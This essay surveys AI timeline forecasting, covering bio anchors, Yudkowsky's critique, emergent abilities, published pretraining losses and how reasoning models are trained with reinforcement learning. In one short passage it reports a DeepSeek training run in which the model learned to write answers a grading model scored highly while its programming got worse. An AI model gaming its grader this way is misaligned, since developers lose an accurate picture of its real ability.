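Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop in which AI helps with research, which makes effective compute grow faster, and the resulting systems help even more. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, this addition moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

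Astral Codex Ten also describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. In Epoch's data, it grew 10.7-fold a year, with 3.6-fold growth in compute multiplied by a threefold gain from better methods. With these figures, Davidson's model gave a date of 2030.

A rough calculation shows why the date moved so far. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so a threshold of 10³⁴ was 10.5 powers of ten away. Effective compute would take 19 years to reach the threshold if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and about ten if it grew 10.7-fold.

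### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about human-level AI since the 1990s, rejects this whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. He begins with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and expected human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but nobody knew how to program one to think like a person.

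Yudkowsky says the date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need given that knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these. He argues that a developer who knew enough could build a human-level mind with less computation than a brain uses, while one who knew almost nothing might have to repeat evolution. An estimate based on today's methods therefore does not show when AI built with undiscovered methods will arrive.

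He compares counting a brain's operations to measuring its power use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently.

Cotra had allowed for better methods by assuming they improve at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky doubts that such a rate can represent them. He estimates that her rate implied a gain of about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021, so a researcher with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. But in 2006 researchers had barely begun to train networks more than a few layers deep, and making the networks wider helped little. The winning entry in a 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. Its creators had no standard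 way to get a better result by training one much larger model.

This applies the demonstration-first argument to forecasting. Until someone finds a method that can use more compute, no one can usefully estimate how much human-level AI would need. Yudkowsky also doubted that the current method would go much further. He suspected that a GPT-style model enlarged to the size of a brain would stop improving at about the level expected of GPT-4.

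He raises one good objection on his opponents' behalf, which is that if he thinks Cotra's figure is too high, he should at least accept it as an upper bound. He concedes that this has some merit, but says that the estimate tells us very little and that his own reasons for expecting AI sooner have nothing to do with it.

### The replies

Cotra's defenders mostly treat her figure as an upper bound. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so by the time a developer can afford it, someone will probably have succeeded that way or found something cheaper. This argument assumes that 2020 methods would succeed at some scale. Cotra gave a 90% chance that they would succeed with no more compute than her evolution anchor, and an 80% chance with no more than her long-horizon anchor. Yudkowsky challenges this assumption when he expresses doubts about GPT-style models.

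One commenter on Cotra's forum post compares her framework to a climate model and argues that critics can put their own assumptions into it. Someone who thinks data is the main constraint can raise the 2020 compute requirement and enter a trend for data instead. The framework is therefore useful for finding where people disagree, but the accuracy of its forecasts depends on the numbers they enter.

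By August 2022 Cotra had moved her own median forecast to 2040, mainly because she now required less of the model. She had pictured one able to do almost everything a remote scientific worker does, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could do the rest. The quick feedback from writing and testing code also made the shorter horizons more plausible. Her earlier estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 had been too low by nearly a factor of ten.

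Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra had admitted she researched least. She had assumed gains of about 30% a year, but they were 200% in the later data. Her 2022 changes were mostly to other parts of the forecast, so two people could correct it for different reasons and still reach similar dates.

Contrary to Yudkowsky's doubts, GPT-style models have advanced far beyond GPT-4. According to Astral Codex Ten, no new paradigm had replaced deep learning by February 2026, and reasoning models were too small a change to count as one. But it credits him with seeing that AI could arrive before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it. He was also right that the compute required was the hardest quantity to predict. Forecasters could later express the improvement in methods as a yearly rate, but in 2020 Cotra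 had no reliable way to know what it would be.

### A threshold of 10³⁴, six years later

A requirement of 10³⁴ operations with 2020 methods is within the range of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. If better methods cut the requirement to a third every year, it falls by a factor of 3⁶, or 729, in six years. If they cut it to a sixth every year, it falls by a factor of 6⁶, or 46,656. The last column compares the results with a training run of 10²⁶ operations because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than that.

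| Yearly gain from better methods | Operations required in 2026 | Multiple of a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, Cotra's approximate assumption | 2 × 10³³ | 21 million |
| Threefold | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 140,000 |
| Sixfold | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2,100 |

Even with sixfold gains, the requirement is 2,100 times the size of the run. Including compute used outside the final run closes little of the gap. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research compute as on the final runs of released models, so counting all of it might raise the total by a factor of ten.

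The compute threshold may have been too high. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 2026 training run of 10²⁶ operations is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ operations with 2020 methods. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the equivalent is about 5 × 10³⁰. Both figures lie between the medians of Cotra's lifetime and short-horizon anchors, to which she gave a combined probability of 25%. If today's models are close to human level, her lower anchors were more accurate.

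Methods may also have improved faster than the table assumes. The compute needed would have had to fall about 21-fold every year for 10²⁶ operations to do in 2026 what would have taken 10³⁴ in 2020. That rate is well above the usual estimates, but Astral Codex Ten notes that measured rates can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. A high threshold with fast progress would lead to the same result in 2026 as a low threshold with slow progress, so we can't tell from the size of a successful run which was right.

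Alternatively, today's systems may not be the kind of AI the threshold describes, in which case the threshold is still ahead. Cotra meant AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and in November 2026 no model met, on any task, the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. If the compute used in training runs grows 3.6-fold a year from 10²⁶ FLOP, effective compute would reach the threshold around 2031 with threefold yearly gains from better methods, or around 2029 with sixfold gains.

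These readings are hard to choose between because people disagree about how close current models are to human level. The models are so good at mathematics and programming that they seem unlikely to need thousands of times more compute, so the threshold was probably too high for those abilities. It could still be about right for learning an unfamiliar job over several months. Yudkowsky would reject all three readings, since he never thought the number described a machine that anyone would build.

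### What forecasters extrapolate now

Forecasters now rely less on estimates of the brain's computing power and more on what models can already do. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates the length of task a model can complete (its time horizon). If the time horizon doubled every 170 days, models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, and automation might then speed up AI research substantially. The author was not very confident in this forecast, partly because growth in compute would probably slow towards the end of that period.

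The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still uses effective compute, but it has used measured time horizons to estimate how much of it automating programming would take. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously improve itself. The threshold is still a judgement, but forecasters can check progress towards it whenever someone tests a new model, which they couldn't do with Cotra's anchors.

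Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) measures AI progress in effective compute or on a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It forecasts that progress will be a decent amount faster in 2026 than in 2025. An earlier forecast had 2026 slower, and it changed partly because models had become more useful for AI research than expected.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (December 2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, the size of the largest pretraining run is the wrong measure for forecasting when such a researcher will arrive.

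## Whether better prediction brings new abilities

Scaling laws support the claim that more compute makes a model better at predicting text. The compute-led view depends on a second claim, that a better predictor can do things a worse one could not. Otherwise, a developer could keep lowering the loss and get only a better predictor of text. Gwern supported the second claim by asking what a model would have to understand to remove its last errors, and Pachocki by describing the order in which abilities appeared at OpenAI.

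Researchers can test the claim by training models of the same design at several sizes and observing which tasks each one learns. Since late 2026, they have also been able to compare the losses of well-known commercial models with their abilities.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Loss falls smoothly as a model grows, but scores on particular tasks may stay flat and then jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper lists dozens of examples. On arithmetic problems such as adding three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Google's LaMDA improved in the same way, but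 only at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations.

Another of their examples is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, and they suggested building a model that reads in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which also reads from left to right, later did better than guessing, with 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. The ability did not need a new design, although it was reasonable to think so in 2020.

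Such jumps fit the compute-led view because nobody had to invent anything to get them. But they make it harder to plan a data centre, because nobody can tell from a flat line of scores whether the next tenfold increase in computing power will bring a jump.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all L tokens of an answer right is p^L.

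| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect 5-token answer | Chance of a perfect 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

If a test gives no credit for nearly correct answers and each answer is 20 tokens long, raising a model's accuracy on each token from 50% to 80% barely changes its score. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% increases the score from 12% to 82%. The model improves throughout, but nearly all of the increase in its score comes late.

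Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens it got wrong, and the jump became a steady climb. They also gave the smaller models many more problems and found some ability that shorter tests had missed. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps came from two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Using similar scoring, the team also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

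This supports the compute-led view against the claim that some abilities are missing altogether, because several abilities that looked missing were only weak. But users often need the whole answer to be correct. One false step invalidates a proof, so a mathematician who works with these models sees something like the last column of the table, however smoothly p improves.

If a suitable test exists, a developer can sometimes forecast a model's score on it. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes successfully predicting how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

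Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) examined the link between loss and ability in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of several sizes on the same text with the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Models with equal loss did about equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold. This happened even with scoring rules that gave partial credit, so the choice of scoring rule probably does not explain every jump in scores.

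In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, however, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. On other tasks, scores jumped, fluctuated, failed to improve or got worse as models grew. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the pattern completely. Du's team used the same training text and tokenizer throughout, which commercial developers rarely do from one model to the next.

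### OpenAI's figures

Until November 2026, outsiders could study the link between loss and ability only in small or old models, because the leading companies treated their losses as trade secrets. OpenAI then published its losses to support a proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the company measured each model on the same snapshot of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

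The table pairs the losses OpenAI reported with the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The middle column converts each loss into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token.

| Loss | Typical probability | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 (recent models) | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
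| 0.76 (a model Pachocki does not name) | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | About 50% | Not specified |

The mathematical results are the most striking. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that after the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

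The losses also fell much faster in 2026 than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the newer rate and nearly three years at the older one.

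The older rate averages a period of fast improvement and a period of almost none. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed until improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. thezvi points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as the older GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's models became far more capable during those flat years. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the ECI began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. thezvi concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after pretraining.

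Lewis warns that a shared flaw in measurement, such as the choice of benchmarks, could produce both accelerations, so together they are weaker evidence than they look. But even if progress did not accelerate, it continued at its earlier pace for almost three years with very little help from better prediction at OpenAI.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

In December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in reply and compared both companies' figures with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the results for four OpenAI models:

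| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

AECI uses Epoch AI's statistical method with many more tests. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with scores on Epoch AI's own index. Anthropic estimated that its best models gained about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about a year and a half of progress.

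Better prediction cannot explain those 22 points, because the two models predict almost equally well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train o1 and o3 to reason at length. A better predictor can also be the less capable model. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3.

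GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 make a fairer test of what lower loss contributes, since OpenAI trained neither of them as a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss was lower by 0.028, and it scored 10 points higher. That is only one pair of models, and they may differ in their later training as well, but the result is what someone who holds the compute-led view would predict. Arranged by loss and by type of training, the scores leave one gap:

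| | Not trained as a reasoning model | Trained as a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | GPT-4o: 127 | o3: 149 |
| Loss of about 0.88 | GPT-4.5: 137 | No published score |

If the gains from better prediction and from RL add up, a version of GPT-4.5 trained like o3 would score about 159. Pachocki thinks that later training mostly draws on what the model gained in pretraining, so he might expect RL to add more to GPT-4.5 and the score to be higher. The score would be lower if RL mainly taught o3 things that GPT-4.5 had already learned from text. We would learn more about the link between prediction and ability from testing such a model than from another year of falling losses.

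Kaplan's figures do not show whether RL created o3's extra ability or brought out an ability the pretrained model already had. The loss would be the same either way because it covers only pretraining, as Pachocki had already conceded. The comparison therefore refutes the idea that loss determines what a finished system can do, but not Pachocki's claim that lower loss gives later training more to draw on.

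The effects of extra training are also hard to separate from those of extra thinking time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that within the same few months, developers began using more inference compute, relying more heavily on RL, and having models write out their reasoning. Some of o3's advantage over GPT-4o must come from its longer reasoning on each problem, but AECI scores alone don't show how much.

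The gains may also depend on the choice of tests. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures of capability. On the fourth, which was based on WeirdML V2, scores rose in a straight line. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on work under such conditions. If so, RL brought large gains on the kinds of task that developers trained models on and much smaller gains elsewhere, and an index made up mostly of those kinds of task would overstate RL's general effect.

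According to IT之家, Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Neither a loss figure nor a benchmark that checks only final answers would reveal this ability.

### Doubts about the measurements

OpenAI's figures may not even reliably measure how well its models predict. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published losses do not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the tokenizer splits the text into. If the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 gives a total error of 910. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 gives a total of about 859, which is 5.6% lower, although the loss per token fell by less than 1%.

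A difference of that size would mean that part of the flat stretch after GPT-4 was a real improvement, and the gap between loss and ability would narrow a little. It would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 if all three used the new tokenizer. It also would not explain the steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, suggests that companies report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total error by the size of the file, which stays the same however a developer splits the text into tokens.

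The choice of test text causes a different problem. A developer that adds more code to its training data will usually lower its loss on code, whether or not the model improves at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced this problem when they trained small models on text collections from different years. They decided that loss on one fixed dataset could not fairly compare models trained on different data, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead.

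OpenAI's models have the same problem, since the company has presumably changed its training data many times since 2022. Part of the fall in 2026 may reflect more or better code in the training data. Pachocki accepts the point for the oldest models, writing that their performance on code is a poor guide to their general ability. He thinks comparing old and new models on general text would be informative. A similar bend in losses on novels, news and scientific papers would make the acceleration much more convincing.

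According to thezvi, OpenAI admits that the test set is also small. Chance alone should not matter much, because every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually hard file raises all the losses together. Repeated use is more worrying, because a team that spends years choosing among designs by their loss on the same small set of files will sometimes keep a change that happens to suit those files. Some of the apparent progress would then disappear on new text.

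The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts it but does not rule it out. Microsoft has since provided a partial check by testing its own pretrained model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's code with OpenAI's tokenizer. The loss was 0.819, close to that of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. So OpenAI's models are not the only ones with low losses on this test, but one result from another company cannot show when losses began to fall faster.

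MAI-2 could also help test the link between loss and ability. If loss is a good guide to how capable later training can make a model, Microsoft should be able to make MAI-2 roughly as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol by training it in a similar way. If the result were much weaker despite the equal losses, loss would be a worse guide than Pachocki supposes.

Even a real acceleration has several possible explanations. METR's fit plots loss against release dates, so a company that suddenly spent far more on pretraining could produce the same bend as one that had found better methods. We therefore cannot infer from the bend how much compute it took to lower the loss, and the compute-led view depends on that quantity. Pachocki credits both research and compute and gives automation a smaller part, although he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

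### Which ability comes next

Pachocki acknowledges that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. Yudkowsky goes further, saying nobody predicted which ability would appear where on OpenAI's chart.

Lower loss could still bring new abilities even if nobody can foresee them, and the experiments by Du's team are good evidence that it does when the training method stays the same. But this unpredictability weakens the argument from OpenAI's history. The loss of OpenAI's models fell over time as their abilities grew, so any list of abilities in order of appearance will line up with the losses. OpenAI's headcount would probably line up about as well. thezvi makes a similar objection, asking how much of the correlation exists only because everything keeps improving.

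The mathematical breakthroughs are better evidence than the rest of the list. OpenAI had given open problems to earlier models, so it knew roughly what they could do, and the results changed soon after it switched to a better predictor. But a new model normally also comes with new RL, and o3 shows how much RL can add even when the loss doesn't change. To isolate the effect of prediction, OpenAI would have to give an older pretrained model the same later training and test it on the same problems.

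A forecast would also help, and Pachocki offers two. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Almost any new ability would fit that forecast, and a failure to find one would not count against it. His other forecast is easier to check. He thinks AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the recent one in mathematics, but he does not say at what loss this should happen.

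OpenAI could predict GPT-4's programming score because it already had the problems and its smaller models could solve some of them, which gave it a curve to extend. Nobody has such a curve for learning an unfamiliar job over several months, or for original research in neuroscience. We therefore don't know how low a model's loss would have to be for either ability, or whether any loss would be low enough. A developer that trains a larger model in the hope of gaining such abilities will learn whether the investment has paid off only when the model does the work.

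## Reasoning models as a test case

OpenAI's o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o, though it is barely better at predicting text. Between the two models, OpenAI learned how to train reasoning models. Other developers soon did the same, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in detail, so outsiders can see what the new training contributed and what it depended on.

Reasoning models appear to be a case in which someone demonstrated a capability and developers then scaled it up. Whether they are depends on what the models could already do before the new training began.

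### From a prompt to a training method

By 2022, researchers had found that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, users could prompt a model to do this with a few worked examples or just the words "Let's think step by step". This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, does not change the model's parameters, so the ability to benefit from it must have come from earlier training.

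In the same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, a method for improving a model's reasoning by training it on its own output. The model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers. The researchers keep the attempts that reach the right answer, train the model on them, and repeat.

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. It also shows that o1's AIME accuracy rose by a nearly constant amount each time compute was multiplied by the same factor, both for compute used in RL and for compute used to think about each problem. OpenAI added that the limits on scaling this approach differ substantially from those on pretraining.

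OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, after training it with about ten times as much RL compute as o1. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses a chart that combines the two models' training. In it, accuracy on a version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew about 10,000-fold. The chart does not show whether OpenAI also changed its training recipe between the models.

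DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The model scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, about the same as o1. DeepSeek also described R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first being trained on examples of good reasoning.

### How the training works

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had been through pretraining only. The training repeats five steps:

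1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths question with a numerical answer or a programming task with tests.
2. Have the model write 16 attempts, each with reasoning followed by an answer.
3. Score each attempt 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A separate score rewards the model for keeping its reasoning apart from its answer.
4. Subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.
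5. Adjust the model's parameters to make the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely, with a limit on how far each adjustment can go.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every answer gets zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

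The starting model therefore has to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 56% chance of including at least one success. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is only 1.6%, and most of the compute spent on that problem is wasted.

DeepSeek had R1-Zero attempt 32 problems at a time, 16 times each, and repeated the process 10,400 times, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. Nobody had shown it how to do this during reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero had probably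 already seen similar reasoning.

Models learn slowly from RL because a long attempt receives only one score. Ord estimates that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation from RL as from pretraining.

The need for a check also limits what developers can teach this way. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it could not easily tell whether they were correct. To make R1 more helpful, DeepSeek used another model to grade its answers. In one run, the grades kept rising while the model got worse at programming, because it had learned to write answers that the grader scored highly. DeepSeek therefore used this kind of grading only in the last 400 steps of R1's training.

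### The same training on smaller models

DeepSeek had first tried RL on a model with 7 billion parameters and another with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers got longer, they tended to repeat themselves, and the extra reasoning did not make them more accurate. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters all improved substantially.

Suitable training data can apparently make up for some of a small model's lack of parameters. DeepSeek also tried RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME. A version that had been through conventional post-training scored 7.9%. Qwen2-Math-7B came out a month before o1, so it could not have learned its reasoning from o1's answers.

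Small models could also learn to reason by training on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek trained several on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 47.0% when RL was applied to it directly. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%, well above GPT-4o. The small models had the capacity for the skill but could not easily discover it by trial and error, so the larger model had to develop it first.

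### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how RL results change with compute. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour, and the largest run took 100,000. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it regularly on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. Its success rate followed the formula

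R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the success rate after training with an amount of RL compute C.
- R₀ is the success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the success rate that the model would approach with unlimited RL compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the success rate rises.

Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the ceiling. The table compares three recipes using invented values. All start at 20% and have B = 2. The standard recipe has a ceiling of 60% and makes half its gain in 2,000 GPU-hours. The slow recipe has the same ceiling but needs twice as many GPU-hours to make half its gain. The low-ceiling recipe needs half as many as the standard recipe but can never pass 50%.

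| GPU-hours | Standard recipe | Slow recipe | Low-ceiling recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28% | 22% | 35% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 28% | 44% |
| 4,000 | 52% | 40% | 48% |
| 8,000 | 58% | 52% | 50% |
| 16,000 | 59% | 58% | 50% |

A developer with enough chips can make up for the recipe that improves slowly. The recipe that looks best in a short trial levels off at a low level of performance, and more chips don't raise that limit.

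Khatri's team found that most changes to how they averaged and normalised the training signal, or chose the order of problems, mainly affected speed, as did keeping the chips busier. The ceiling depended more on the rule for turning scores into adjustments, the number of problems in each batch, and how long the model could reason. Numerical precision also affected the ceiling, because the software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%.

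The division between changes that raise the ceiling and changes that affect speed is not clean. The team combined its best choices into one recipe, then undid them one at a time. Most of these versions had similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. A change that seems to raise the ceiling of a poor recipe may therefore add little to a good one.

Starting with a stronger model had a clearer effect. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute, and its estimated performance ceiling was much higher. This supports the compute-led view that a larger pretraining run makes later training more effective.

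RL forecasts do not yet reach as far as those for pretraining. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's programming score from far smaller models, whereas Khatri's team usually fitted its curve to the first half of a run and predicted the second half. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in programming and planning. According to the paper, the plateau usually appears very late in training, so many researchers fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead. Both formulas fit well until a run gets close to its ceiling, so a developer cannot be sure before then how much improvement is left.

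### Longer thinking and the price of a gain

RL also made it worthwhile to have a model reason at greater length. DeepSeek compared R1 with GPT-4o on problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 16 attempts used more tokens than R1 but barely improved GPT-4o's score. The attempts were independent, so GPT-4o could not correct a mistake from one attempt in the next.

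R1 also adjusted its effort, using fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Ord sees the same effect when comparing Claude 3.6 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two Anthropic models probably built from the same base. Reasoning training helped somewhat even when answers stayed the same length, but most of the gain came from answers about 30 times as long, a length the earlier model could not have used productively.

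Ord then estimates how much compute a given gain requires. On o1's two charts, 100 times as much thinking raised AIME accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so the rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL. He also considers a larger gain, the step from one GPT generation to the next, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggested that inference would have to grow about 1,000-fold to have the same effect. Ord doubles the number of zeros for RL, which gives about 1,000,000-fold.

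| Gain | Pretraining compute | Inference compute | RL compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy from 20% to 80% | No estimate | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT generation | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Scaling up RL was still cheap at first because developers had used so little of it. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, as appeared to be the case with xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, ten times as much RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord wrote in November 2025 that RL might bring another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which cheap gains would end.

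His figures are rough because they come from the slopes of a few published charts and mainly from one test. He also assumes that the recipe stays about as efficient as it was, but Khatri's results show how much a better recipe can change that efficiency. The rapid progress of 2026 does not refute him, because developers could also draw on better pretraining. But he was wrong to think pretraining gains had stalled, as OpenAI's falling losses show.

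### Did RL create the ability or draw it out?

Pachocki's description of later training as a way to elicit latent abilities has experimental support. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how many problems models solved at least once in many attempts, before and after RL. If RL teaches something new, the trained model should solve problems that the original never does.

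They found the reverse. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems and tested it on the same problems as training went on:

| RL steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

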